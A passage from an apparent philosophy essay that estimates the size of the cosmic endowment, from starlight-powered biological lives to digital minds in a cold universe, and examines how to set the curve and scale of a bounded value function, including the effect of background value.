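Bostrom made two estimates of how many people a star could support. The cautious estimate is 10 billion biological humans around an average star. The other assumes that people could live as computer simulations. With very advanced technology, the resources of one star might power 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17 per second, so each star could run 10^25 minds at once. Simulating enough of their surroundings to give them ordinary human experiences would take little extra computation.

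The second estimate is 10^15 times the first, which is the largest single increase in the calculation from matter to value. This increase depends partly on engineering. The figure of 10^42 comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury about computers that surround a star. The increase also depends on whether simulated minds have experiences, which we can't determine from physics. If they don't, the factor of 10^15 no longer applies. Bostrom gave the biological figure so that the argument wouldn't depend on whether they do.

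Over 10 billion years, a star's light could support 10^18 biological lives of a century each, or 10^33 digital ones. Using these counts to measure value assumes that every life is equally good and that the value of lives adds up, as the linear scale requires.

### Computing now or waiting for the cold

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation could do far more computation with the same energy if it waited. Erasing one bit of information releases heat, and Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy required at k_B × T × ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Reversible computing can avoid most erasures, but correcting errors always requires some. The sky will eventually be the coldest natural place to send the heat. The cosmic background radiation, left over from the early universe, is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero,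 and it cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum near 10^-30 degrees, because the universe's horizon gives off faint radiation that never cools. A joule would then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today.

With a multiplier that large, how far a civilisation can reach hardly matters. In the cold era, the mass of the Earth alone could power more computation than the whole observable universe could now. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilisations with bounded utility functions might therefore be content to stay at home and wait.

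Hardware would limit the gain from cooling long before the temperature reached its floor. Below about 10^-8 degrees, further cooling stops making memory more reliable, because quantum tunnelling can still flip bits. The sky should reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation the size of a supercluster could then perform 10^93 erasures. At the floor it could perform 10^115, but each one would take 100 quadrillion years to cool off. A civilisation that had to finish within 10^33 years, before protons decay, would run hotter. They give its total as 10^80 erasures, though their energy and temperature figures imply about 10^90. Ord treats all these totals as upper bounds, since reliable hardware may be impossible at such low temperatures.

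Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that there is no reason to wait. The original argument works only if a civilisation's store of energy can do work but can't absorb any disorder, so that all the waste heat has to go into the sky. But the universe is full of hot things near cold things, and a heat engine running between two of them can power the erasures and dump the disorder into the colder one. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky. A civilisation could go on like this until it controlled all accessible matter and had brought it to a single temperature. Even then, it could trap background radiation in an insulated container and use the difference in temperature later, for as long as it had matter left to build with.

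Waiting would help only after all that. Bennett and colleagues compare a greedy civilisation, which exploits every small drop in the sky's temperature as it happens, with a patient one, which waits for the final temperature. The greedy one gains almost nothing from the cooling, while the patient one can perform a number of erasures inversely proportional to the final temperature. So the dispute is mainly about timing. If Bennett and colleagues are right, we could start early and still gain from waiting later, and the total for the cosmic endowment could include that gain. However, they doubt whether the gain would remain in a more realistic model, because no insulation is perfect and shedding heat becomes slower as the radiation thins out.

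### Low, middle and high estimates

The high estimate assumes that we reach nearly the whole affectable universe and feed all its ordinary matter to black holes, which yields about 3 × 10^67 joules. At 10^-8 kelvin, each joule erases 10^31 bits, which makes about 3 × 10^98 erasures. If a mind needs 10^17 operations per second and each operation erases one bit, a century of life takes 3 × 10^26 erasures, so the total is about 10^72 lives. The middle and low estimates use Bostrom's figures for a single star. The last column assumes that a common-sense utopia has 10 billion people and lasts 5 billion years.

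| Estimate of E | Reach | Use of resources | Lives of a century | Common-sense utopias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A tenth of light speed, 10^18 stars | Biological people living on starlight for 10 billion years | 10^36 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Middle | Near light speed, 10^21 stars | Digital minds running on starlight for 10 billion years | 10^54 | 2 × 10^36 |
| High | Near light speed, all ordinary matter | Energy from black holes, digital minds in the cold era | 10^72 | 2 × 10^54 |

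Between the low and middle estimates, faster travel adds three orders of magnitude and digital minds add fifteen. Between the middle and high estimates, extra energy adds about three, computers that work at the thermodynamic limit add seven (Bradbury's design falls far short of that limit), and waiting for the universe to cool adds eight. None of the estimates is an absolute limit. Waiting until the universe reaches its minimum temperature would add 22 more orders of magnitude to the high estimate, and a civilisation confined to the Milky Way would fall far below the low one.

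MacAskill valued a society around every star at 10^22 common-sense utopias because each star supported a society about the size of one such utopia. That is close to the low estimate without its speed limit. Anyone who believes in digital minds should therefore expect an endowment many orders of magnitude larger, which matters for choosing the value function's scale.

### If the standard cosmology is wrong

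The estimates all assume that the expansion will go on accelerating. In the standard model, ΛCDM, a cosmological constant (Λ) drives the acceleration, which means that dark energy keeps the same density everywhere and forever. Cosmologists describe alternatives with a number, w, equal to the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1. Ord considers what would happen if w had some other constant value:

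- Between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies is ever within reach.
- Between −1/3 and 0, it doesn't accelerate, and a traveller could pass any number of galaxies given enough time.
- Below −1, the expansion becomes infinite in a finite time. This "Big Rip" would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, so a civilisation might have much less time to use what it had reached.

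Even the second case might not offer infinite resources. Most physicists suspect that matter eventually decays, in which case late arrivals would find only scattered particles that take more energy to collect than they provide. But Ord thinks it might just be possible to do an infinite amount of computation with a finite supply of energy, using a scheme the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979. The cosmic endowment would then have no finite value for a calibrated function to use.

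Until 2024, observations seemed consistent with a cosmological constant. The evidence against one has come mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies and measures cosmic distances using a regular spacing in how they cluster. In March 2025 the DESI team published results from 14 million galaxies. Combined with measurements of the background radiation, they favoured dark energy that changes over time, at 3.1 sigma. Sigma measures how far data depart from a theory's prediction, in units of the expected random error, and physicists usually want 5 to announce a discovery. Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can work out, provide a separate measure of distance. A table in *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) shows that adding supernova data changed the result to 2.8, 3.8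 or 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three catalogues was used.

Some of that evidence has since weakened. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026) reports that better calibration of the supernovae lowered the two highest results to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. The lowest of the three rose to 3.2 sigma in the *Swampland* table, so the catalogues now nearly agree. Lahav and Shah equate 3.2 sigma with odds of only about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. Results of this strength have disappeared before when cosmologists improved their data.

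The largest consistent catalogue also favours changing dark energy, though not strongly. Tucker (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, merged two of the earlier collections into a set of 2,884 supernovae and combined it with the galaxy maps and background radiation. The preference for changing dark energy was 2.5 or 3.1 sigma, depending on the statistical method, and a Bayesian comparison gave only weak support. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (July 2026), which uses the light that hydrogen clouds absorb from distant quasars, reported a preference of 2.7 sigma.

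In 2025, Son and colleagues made a more radical claim that would directly affect how far we could reach. They argued that the brightness of these supernovae depends on the age of the stars that explode. Distant supernovae come from younger stars, and correcting for this seemed to show that the expansion is no longer accelerating. In two separate replies in 2026, Wiseman and colleagues and Murakami and colleagues examined the ages of the galaxies where supernovae occur and did not find an effect large enough to support the claim. Lahav and Shah side with them. So far, acceleration today is much better established than how dark energy will behave in the future.

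The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project that has run for about 20 years, published its final results in 2026. They don't quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). But when cosmologists combine the survey's data with DESI's and assume that w is constant, they get −0.96, give or take 0.03, which is within the ordinary margin of error of −1. Defenders of the standard model see this as evidence for it, since there is no obvious reason why changing dark energy should average out so close to a constant. Neutrino masses, however, favor changing dark energy. Laboratory experiments show that the masses of the three kinds of neutrino add up to at least 0.058 electronvolts, while the standard model, fitted to the latest data, requires a total below 0.048, a conflict that disappears if dark energy changes.

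Experts weigh the evidence for changing dark energy differently. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Lahav and Shah give the Scottish legal verdict "Not Proven". *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) cites a projection that galaxy maps and background radiation will bring the evidence to only 3.9 sigma, even if DESI's run is extended. It proposes using DESI to follow up supernovae that the new Rubin Observatory discovers, with the aim of passing 5 sigma.

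The size of the cosmic endowment depends heavily on how dark energy behaves in the future. Ord's three cases assume a constant w, but w changes over time in the fits that DESI made famous. Lahav and Shah extend one such fit into the future and find that dark energy fades until, about 6 billion years from now, matter dominates again and the expansion slows. The expansion never reverses, so this example doesn't lead to the "Big Crunch" that Schilling mentions as a remote possibility, but it does remove the finite limit on our reach. In a universe dominated by matter, the comoving volume (volume with cosmic expansion factored out) that a light signal can cover grows in proportion to time. In this example, that volume would be more than 100,000 times today's affectable universe by the end of star formation, perhaps 100 trillion years from now, and about 10^25 times by 10^34 years, when protons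 might begin to decay.

This is more a reason to be uncertain about E than an estimate of it. The fits describe w with a straight line, w = w0 + wa(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today and w0 and wa are fitted to the data. The line summarizes the past, when a was below 1. Extended into the future, it makes w rise without limit, so it can't be correct for the distant future. Dark energy could weaken for a while and then settle at a value that keeps our reach finite. No measurement of the past can rule that out, so even a 5 sigma discovery would leave the size of the endowment uncertain until someone found out what dark energy is.

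### Sharing the universe with others

Other civilisations could reduce our share even if the standard cosmology is right. Bostrom warned that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody else will settle parts of it before we arrive. Any civilisation that exists now within 33 billion light years of us, twice the radius of the affectable universe, could in principle compete with us for part of it.

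Nobody seems to have reached us, which is some evidence about how common expanding civilisations are. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backwards to count the galaxies from which probes could already have arrived. They found 263,000 for probes that left a billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million for probes that left five billion years ago at 99% of it. If one expanding civilisation had arisen for every 388 million galaxies by five billion years ago, we might easily have been missed. But the affectable universe contains about 20 times that many galaxies by the same method of counting, so we could expect about 20 rivals in it. An equal division would leave us around 5%, a loss of a little over one order of magnitude, which is small compared with the uncertainty about digital minds or waiting for the universe to cool.

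The true number of rivals could be higher, because the absence of visitors is weaker evidence that rivals are rare than it seems. If an older civilisation had taken over the Milky Way and used up its planets, we wouldn't be here to notice. Sandberg and colleagues also suggest that older civilisations may have already claimed large regions and be lying dormant until the universe cools. Bennett and colleagues' objection makes that less likely, because civilisations would have no reason to stay quiet if they gained nothing by waiting.

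If dark energy does fade, other civilisations might keep our share finite. Ord points out that in a large enough universe with no limit on travel, they are bound to appear, however improbable they are on any one planet. Their territories would eventually surround ours. Whether we should count the good they do with those resources as a loss depends on whether the value function covers the whole universe or only the difference we make.

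We might also get very little warning of another civilisation's expansion. If its probes travel at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the light from the start of the expansion. A region billions of light years away could therefore look empty to astronomers even though civilisations had already claimed most of it.

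## The shape of the function and how to set its scale

The estimates of the cosmic endowment in the previous section run from about 10^18 to 10^54 common-sense utopias. To turn one of these estimates into a value function, we have to choose a curve that starts straight and then levels off, and decide how large k should be compared with E.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes the general method, which is to add up everyone's wellbeing and then put the total through a strictly increasing function with an upper bound. More wellbeing therefore always has more value, even if the difference is minute. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* points out that any bounded increasing function, such as arctan, can rank every gamble over finite populations, though not over infinite ones. So the arguments for a bound don't determine which curve to use. A curve whose scale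 is easy to read off helps with calibration.

### Three curves

Let x be an amount of good on the linear scale, counted in lives or in utopias. Three simple candidates are:

- **Exponential:** V(x) = k(1 − e^(−x/k))
- **Hyperbolic:** V(x) = kx/(k + x)
- **Capped line:** V(x) = x up to k, and V(x) = k for anything larger

Each function has an upper bound of k and a slope of 1 at zero, so small amounts of good have almost exactly their linear value. The function with a ceiling of 100 in earlier examples was exponential. With a hyperbolic function and the same ceiling, 10 lives would have a value of 9.1 instead of 9.5, and 100 lives would have a value of 50 instead of 63.

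The value of one more life is proportional to the distance left to the bound on the exponential curve, and to the square of that distance on the hyperbolic curve. Halfway to the bound, another life adds half as much as the first one did on the exponential curve, but only a quarter as much on the hyperbolic curve. The hyperbolic curve bends earlier but takes far longer to level off. At ten times k, it is still 9% short of the bound, while the exponential curve is within 0.005%.

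A calibrated function should be nearly linear up to E, and the table shows how close the smooth curves come. The last two columns give the probability at which a gamble between using the whole endowment and going extinct is exactly as good as using half the endowment for certain. On a linear theory, that probability is 50%.

| Scale | Value of the whole endowment as a share of E, exponential | Same, hyperbolic | Chance of the whole that matches half for certain, exponential | Same, hyperbolic |
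|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = E | 63% | 50% | 62% | 67% |
| k = 10E | 95% | 91% | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| k = 100E | 99.5% | 99% | 50.1% | 50.2% |

A scale of k = E is therefore too low for a function that should be nearly linear within our reach. To keep the value of the whole endowment within 1% of linear, k has to be about 50E on the exponential curve and 99E on the hyperbolic one. Other curves stay nearly straight for longer. Tanh, which Forethought uses as an example, gives 76% of the linear value at k = E and 99.7% at k = 10E when scaled the same way. Its departure from a straight line is very small at first because it grows with the cube of x rather than the square.

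The capped line is linear up to k, so k = E is high enough. Past k it is flat. Once a world contains k units of good, another billion happy lives make it no better, which breaks Forethought's requirement that value always increase. The capped line also changes our attitude to risk abruptly. Someone with slightly less than half of k should accept any gamble that raises the expected amount of good, provided that no prize exceeds k, but someone who already has k should refuse any risk, however large the prize. If our estimate of E turned out to be too low, the capped line would give us no reason to use the resources we had overlooked, while the smooth curves would give us some reason, however weak.

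A drawback of a smooth curve is that it implies slight risk aversion at every scale. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a choice between saving 10 lives for certain and a 50–50 chance of saving 9 or 11. The certain option is better on either smooth curve, because the eleventh life adds slightly less value than the tenth. With an exponential curve and a k of 10^33 lives, it is better by about 5 × 10^-34 of a life, too little ever to matter in practice. The aversion becomes noticeable only when the outcomes differ by an appreciable fraction of k.

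The exponential curve also has the unusual advantage that adding a known amount of good to every outcome doesn't change how it ranks gambles, because the addition multiplies each outcome's remaining distance from the bound by the same factor. In *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*, someone worries that a person with a bounded function would have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding how much good to do today, and hopes for a function whose returns diminish proportionately, so that this wouldn't matter. The exponential curve is such a function, but only because it has no lower bound, and it falls more and more steeply below zero.

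The curve we choose must apply to the total good in an outcome, not separately to each addition. The same discussion considers a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Under a bounded function, the ticket may not be worth a dollar, even though a ticket for a hundredth of the prize at the same odds is worth a penny. Someone who valued every penny ticket as if it were their first would buy 100 of them, then exchange the full set for slightly less than a dollar. The replies explain that this is a mistake because each new ticket should count only for what it adds to the tickets already bought, so at some point the person should stop buying. At cosmic scale the error would be large. With an exponential curve and k = E, a hundred separate hundredths of the endowment, each valued from zero, add up to 99.5% of E, but the whole endowment is worth only 63% of E.

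### Gambles on more than the universe could hold

No prize is worth more than k, so a chance p of any prize is worth at most pk. If pk is less than the value of what we would have to give up, no prize is large enough to justify an extreme gamble.

Suppose 10^10 people could live around each of 10^22 stars. Counting only one generation, E is 10^32 lives. If k = 10E, the bound is 10^33 lives, and saving one life for certain is better than a 10^-33 chance of anything. At any better odds, however, a large enough prize justifies letting that person die. At odds of 2 in 10^33, the prize must be about 7 × 10^32 lives on the exponential curve and 10^33 on the hyperbolic curve. Fanaticism is false on either curve, but both still allow trades that most people would call fanatical.

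Many of these trades are possible with prizes that the affectable universe could hold. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes a series of charities. The first saves one life for certain. Each of the others saves 10 lives in expectation, with a larger prize and a lower probability each time, ending with a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. The table shows their values with k set at 10^33 lives, and its last three rows continue the pattern beyond Kosonen's examples.

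| Chance of success | Lives saved if it works | Expected value, exponential | Expected value, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10^-26 | 10^27 | 10 | 10 |
| 10^-32 | 10^33 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 10^-33 | 10^34 | Just under 1 | 0.91 |
| 10^-34 | 10^35 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Kosonen notes that many people find it deeply counterintuitive to let someone die for a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. The calibrated function still ranks the gamble above the certain rescue, because 10^27 lives are only a hundred-thousandth of the endowment E, and both curves are almost perfectly straight at that scale. To reverse the ranking, k would have to be no more than about 10^26 lives, or a millionth of E. With the calibrated k, the certain rescue becomes better only when the odds fall to 10^-33, where the prize is a hundred times the endowment.

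The odds at which saving one life for certain beats a gamble also depend on the physics. If k is ten times the previous section's low, middle and high estimates of E, which count every generation, the certain life wins only against gambles with odds of 10^-37, 10^-55 or 10^-73, or lower. So the more optimistic we are about digital minds or computing in the cold, the longer the odds at which we should let someone die, though nothing about that person has changed. In principle the scale could be higher still. A commenter on *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* points out that "bounded doesn't mean small", and that if all the welfare of ancient Egypt counts as 1, the bound might exceed 10^100.

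The bound takes effect much sooner if the prizes grow faster than the chance of winning falls. Suppose the devil's tickets were for lives instead of years, and each trade multiplied the lives saved by ten and cut the chance by 0.1%. With k at 10^33, someone using the exponential curve should stop after 34 trades, and someone using the hyperbolic curve after 36. Either ticket would have a better than 96% chance of working. The exact scale hardly matters here, because making k ten times larger adds only one trade. Even with k at 10^73, the person using the exponential curve should stop after 74 trades, with a 93% chance of success.

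Whether a very high bound would lead to strange behaviour therefore depends on which gambles are available. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* thinks that with large but bounded utilities, everything "adds up to normality". If some enormous outcome is possible, a sensible way to pursue it is to keep our options open, work out what is going on and stay sane. This seems plausible for someone planning humanity's long-term future, since almost any route to a vast civilisation requires surviving and learning more first. The argument is less reassuring in a case like Kosonen's, where the only way to pursue the enormous outcome is to let someone die now.

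### Gambles on what we could actually reach

MacAskill's original gamble, for an endowment of 10^22 common-sense utopias, is of this kind. Setting k to E favors the guaranteed utopia more than setting it to 10E or 100E would. On the exponential curve, the whole endowment is then worth 63% of its linear value, so the gamble is better than the utopia if its chance of success is above about 1.6 in 10^22. On a linear theory, the threshold is 1 in 10^22.

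The difference amounts to a single coin toss, which would do little to reassure anyone who found the original bet appalling. The chance of 73 heads in a row is about 1.06 in 10^22, so with k = E humanity should turn down that bet and keep the utopia. But the chance of 72 heads is about 2.1 in 10^22, and humanity should accept. The hyperbolic curve has a threshold of 2 in 10^22 and gives the same two answers. Raising k to 10E makes the exponential curve nearly linear within our reach and lowers the threshold to 1.05 in 10^22, so betting on 73 heads is again better than keeping the utopia, by less than 1%.

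To protect the utopia, we would need a far lower bound. If the utopia is to have half of all possible value, e^(−1/k) must equal 1/2, which makes k about 1.44 utopias. For the hyperbolic curve k would be 1, and for the capped line it would be 2. All three are about 22 orders of magnitude below E. A less demanding intuition also requires a small k. Forethought reports that, according to common sense, no future is good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of extinction when we could have a common-sense utopia for certain. If a 0.1% chance of the best possible future is never to be worth more than the utopia, k can be at most about 1,000 utopias. On the exponential curve, similar societies around 5,000 stars would then have more than 99% of all possible value.

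With k at 1.44 utopias, each additional utopia covers half of the remaining distance to the bound. One gives 50% of all possible value, two give 75%, three give 87.5%, and the tenth adds less than 0.1%. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects that someone close to the bound would care less and less about each new thing, until they reached a "utility death". A calibrated function with k = 10E largely avoids this, because even after a civilisation has used the entire endowment, one more utopia would still be worth 90% as much as the first on the exponential curve and 83% on the hyperbolic one. But the same near-linearity made the 73-heads bet better than the utopia. No single function can make the last galaxy matter almost as much as the first and also make one solar system worth half of all possible value.

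MacAskill concludes that a high bound looks particularly "under-motivated", because it doesn't fit our intuitions about common-sense utopia. That is right if those intuitions are the reason for having a bound. The paradoxes of infinite gambles are a separate reason, and any finite bound resolves them. A defender of calibration can use that reason, but should stop presenting the 73-heads case as a problem that calibration solves.

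Protecting the guaranteed utopia might instead require treating risk separately from value. In ordinary expected utility theory, the curve of the value function determines both how much outcomes matter and how willing we are to take risks. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss, separates the two by applying a risk function to probabilities before combining them with utilities. If the risk function squares each probability, a 10% chance of a prize, with nothing otherwise, counts for only 1% of the prize. With k = E and the exponential curve, the gamble on the whole endowment is then worth taking only if its chance of success is more than about 1.3 in 10^11, which is roughly the chance of 36 heads in a row, compared with 72 without the risk function. The guaranteed utopia is also much better than a 10% chance of 20 utopias, the modest bet that MacAskill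 found problematic.

Squaring is an arbitrary choice, and it isn't enough for every case. Even with squaring, a 0.001% chance of the whole endowment is still better than the utopia. A risk function also can't replace the bound. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if every positive probability has some positive weight and utility has no ceiling, a large enough prize can make up for a low probability. Someone could use a risk function for gambles inside the affectable universe and a cosmic bound for prizes beyond it. This would mean giving up the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, never reverses their ranking. That axiom is part of what made expected utility theory attractive.

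### Setting the scale when the endowment is uncertain

So far E has been a single known number. Suppose instead that we think there is a 90% chance that 10^22 stars are within reach and a 10% chance that 10^30 are, as might happen if dark energy fades. If each star can support one common-sense utopia, E is either 10^22 or 10^30 utopias. We can still set k at ten times E, but we have to decide which E to use, or how to combine the two. The table compares five ways of doing this, using exponential curves. "Small" and "large" refer to the universes with 10^22 and 10^30 reachable stars.

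| How we set the scale | Upper bound, in utopias | Value of the large universe compared with the small, both fully used | Large universe's share of the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the median E | 10^23 | 10.5 times | 54% |
| Ten times a high percentile of E | 10^31 | About 10^8 times | Nearly all |
| Average of the two functions, each with slope 1 at zero | 10^30 | About 10^7 times | Nearly all |
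| Average of the two functions, each rescaled to the same bound | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10.6 times | 54% |
| A separate scale in each universe, with equal bounds | Depends on the universe | The same | 10% |

The last column shows how much of the expected value comes from the possibility that the large universe is the real one, assuming we would use every resource in whichever universe is real.

The median is the simplest choice, and it keeps the less likely, large universe from dominating. That universe holds 10^8 times as many utopias but counts only about ten times as much, which roughly cancels out its lower probability. The drawback is that if we then discovered we live in the large universe, we would have almost no reason to use most of its resources. After using a millionth of them, we would have 10^24 utopias and be within 0.005% of the bound. The function, though nearly linear across the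 small universe we had expected, would be almost flat across the large one.

A high percentile avoids that because, with k at 10^31, the function is close to linear in both universes. But the large universe then dominates the expected value, despite its 10% probability. Raising our chance of fully using the small universe by one percentage point is worth only as much as raising our chance in the large one by about a ten-millionth of a percentage point. If the two possibilities call for different preparations, we should prepare almost entirely for the large universe, even though we think it is unlikely. A bound was supposed to prevent this kind of conclusion, but this one doesn't because it is high enough to accommodate the unlikely possibility.

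There is also no obvious percentile to use. In this example, moving from the 89th percentile to the 91st multiplies k by 10^8. MacAskill uses the 99.99th percentile for a related purpose. He defines a "best feasible future" as one at that percentile in the distribution of how well things could go, and gives it a value of 1. The distribution is supposed to come from someone much better informed than we are, so that the benchmark doesn't move whenever we change our minds. This works as a definition because any benchmark can fix a unit. It is less useful for choosing k, because we don't have the better-informed distribution and the choice of percentile can change which gambles we ought to take.

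Averaging the two functions still requires us to choose what to hold fixed. Suppose we first give both a slope of 1 at zero, so that they agree on the value of a single utopia. Their weighted average is nearly straight up to about 10^23 utopias, where the function with the smaller scale levels off. The other has a 10% weight, so value keeps rising at a tenth of the original rate until about 10^31, and the large universe still dominates. Suppose instead that we first give both the same upper bound, so that they agree on the value of the best conceivable world. The function with the larger scale then gives almost no value to anything as small as 10^22 utopias, and the average behaves much as if we had used the median. We can't use physics to decide whether the two functions should agree about a single utopia or about the best conceivable world.

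The remaining method gives each possible universe its own scale, set at ten times the resources it contains. This changes little unless we also rescale the functions to have the same bound, because two nearly linear functions with the same slope would still make the large universe 10^8 times as important as the small one. After rescaling, value depends on the share of available resources that we use well. Filling the large universe is then exactly as good as filling the small one, so each possibility counts in proportion to its probability.

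Giving each possible universe its own scale looks fair when we compare whole universes, but it has very bad consequences for ordinary choices. A life uses a share of the large universe 10^8 times smaller than its share of the small one, so it has 10^-8 times the value. Suppose one programme would save one person if the universe is small, and another would save 100 million people if it is large. After weighting by probability, the first programme is nine times as good as the second, though it would save far fewer people and their lives are no different. The method also implies that 10^22 utopias in a universe with no room for more are better than 10^29 utopias in a universe that could have held ten times as many. The same amount of good is worth less wherever there is more unused matter around it, so the method no longer values amounts of good. Using one scale for every possible universe at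 least gives the same life the same value.

The most serious test is a small probability that resources are unlimited. Physics doesn't let us rule this out, which was one of the reasons for bounding value. Suppose we think the chance is 1%. The median of E doesn't change, but every percentile above the 99th becomes infinite, including the 99.99th, and a function with an infinite scale is a straight line. Averaging functions that have the same slope also fails. A straight line now has 1% of the weight, so the average has no upper bound and fanaticism returns in full. If we first rescale the functions to have the same bound, the average stays bounded, because a function's contribution at any finite amount of good shrinks to zero as its scale increases.

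That rules out two of the methods for anyone who takes the possibility of unlimited resources seriously, unless they cap the largest scale at a finite figure and justify it. Of the methods in the table, only the median and the equal-bound average keep the bound finite and also give the same life the same value in every universe. Both set the scale close to what the more probable physics suggests, so it is likely to be too low if the less probable physics is true.

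How much such an error matters depends on the curve. Suppose we set k at ten times the low estimate in the previous section, or 2 × 10^19 utopias, and later find that digital minds are possible and that E is 2 × 10^36. A civilisation that had used a quadrillionth of those resources would already have a hundred times k. On the exponential curve, it shouldn't accept even a 1 in 10^43 risk of extinction to gain everything else within its reach, but on the hyperbolic curve it should accept a risk of nearly 1%. Setting k too high would cause no comparable problem for gambles over resources within our reach, but would allow gambles at longer odds over resources beyond it.

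The hyperbolic curve is so much more forgiving because it is an average over uncertain scales. Rescaling exponential functions to have the same bound and averaging them in the right proportions gives exactly kx/(k + x). In this average, 63% of the weight is on scales above k, about 10% on scales above 10k and 1% on scales above 100k. The low and high estimates of E differ by 36 orders of magnitude, so someone who took that whole range seriously would need a much wider spread of weights, and a curve that levels off even more slowly.

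## Valuing the whole universe or only the difference we make

The calculations in the previous section all started from zero, counting only the value of what our civilisation makes of its resources. Once we include the background value, B, we have to choose whether to bound the value of the whole universe or only the difference we make.

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that both choices have problems. A bound on the value of the whole universe leaves value practically linear in what we do, because humanity's part of the total is so small. A bound on the difference we make can affect our choices if it is low enough for us to approach, but it violates stochastic dominance, meaning that it can rank one option above another that is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels.

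### Why a large background makes theories linear

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a similar result for many theories that don't simply add up value. Average utilitarianism is the easiest case. Suppose N individuals exist whatever we do, with average welfare c, and one of our options adds n people with total welfare T. The average across everyone is then:

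c + (T − cn) / (N + n)

When N is far larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the largest T − cn. Each person we add contributes their welfare minus c to this quantity. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks the options the same way as critical-level utilitarianism, an additive theory on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed level, here c.

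The background doesn't always have to be enormous. Suppose there are 10 billion people at welfare level 1, and we can either raise them all to level 2 or create a trillion more people at level 1.5. If nobody else exists, the first option gives the higher average, however many people we could create. But if another 3.5 billion individuals exist at level 0, creating the trillion people gives the higher average.

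The general result requires finite populations and a background that keeps the same average welfare as it grows or, for egalitarian theories, the same distribution of welfare. How large the background must be depends on the options. Tarsney and Thomas also show that the theories come to agree about how much better one outcome is than another, so the result extends to gambles with finitely many outcomes, as long as the background is certain to be large enough.

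Variable-value theories, on which extra people matter less as the population grows, also converge on critical-level utilitarianism. Several egalitarian theories converge on additive theories that give priority to the worse off. One exception is a theory that gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the next worse-off person. This theory implies that, against some large background populations, adding one excellent life makes things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

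Tarsney and Thomas think real backgrounds are large. If at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, and a tenth of them died each year, then at least 6.6 × 10^17 have lived in total. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. By comparison, a population of 10 billion people that lasted another billion years would add 10^17 lives. Weighting mammals by brain size and lifespan cuts their number to about 10^13, which is still a thousand times the number of people alive today.

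Even the smallest of these figures changes what average utilitarianism implies about extinction. Suppose 10 billion people are alive now with a welfare of 1, and 10^17 future people would have a welfare of 2 if we avoided a catastrophe that is 50% likely. With no background population, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a loss of about 0.02 units of welfare for each person alive now. With 10^13 background individuals at level 0, the same reduction is worth about 40 units per person at the margin. With 10^20, it is worth about 200,000, the same as on an additive theory.

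Past animals are few compared with the 10^54 lives in the middle estimate of the cosmic endowment, but the inhabitants of other civilisations might not be. Astronomers have detected no curvature in the part of the universe we can see, which implies that the whole universe is at least 150 times as large as the part we can reach, and it may be vastly larger. If civilisations are common, nearly all of them are beyond our influence.

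But a large background population doesn't guarantee a large B. Tarsney and Thomas think that if the background consists mainly of small, short-lived animals, its average welfare is probably close to zero and may be negative. For a bounded function of the total good, 10^20 such lives might hardly count. Even if B is enormous, whether it makes our choices linear depends on the shape of the curve.

### How the effect depends on the curve

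On the hyperbolic curve, Moorhouse and MacAskill are right. Adding x to a background of B raises value by:

(k / (k + B))² × (k + B)x / (k + B + x)

The first factor is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect rankings. The rest is another hyperbolic curve, with a scale of k + B instead of k. If B is 100 times the endowment, the curve is almost straight over the range of outcomes we could bring about, however small k is.

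On the exponential curve, adding x raises value by:

e^(−B/k) × k(1 − e^(−x/k))

The first factor is again the same for every option, so a known background never changes this curve's rankings. This curve is also nearly straight over any stretch that is short compared with k. But if our resources are large compared with k, the bend still matters, even if those resources are a negligible part of the universe.

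The table shows how much this choice matters. Each curve is bounded low enough that, with no background, one common-sense utopia has half of all possible value. A gamble between an ideal society around 10^22 stars and extinction must then have at least an even chance of success to match a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The last column gives the chance required if the rest of the universe already contains 150 times as much good as the ideal society would.

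| Curve | Shape of the curve above a large background | Chance required |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic, with scale k + B | About 1 in 10^22 |
| Exponential | Exponential, with scale k | 1 in 2 |
| Tanh | Exponential, with scale k/2 | 2 in 3 |
| Capped line | Flat | None, since both options are worthless |

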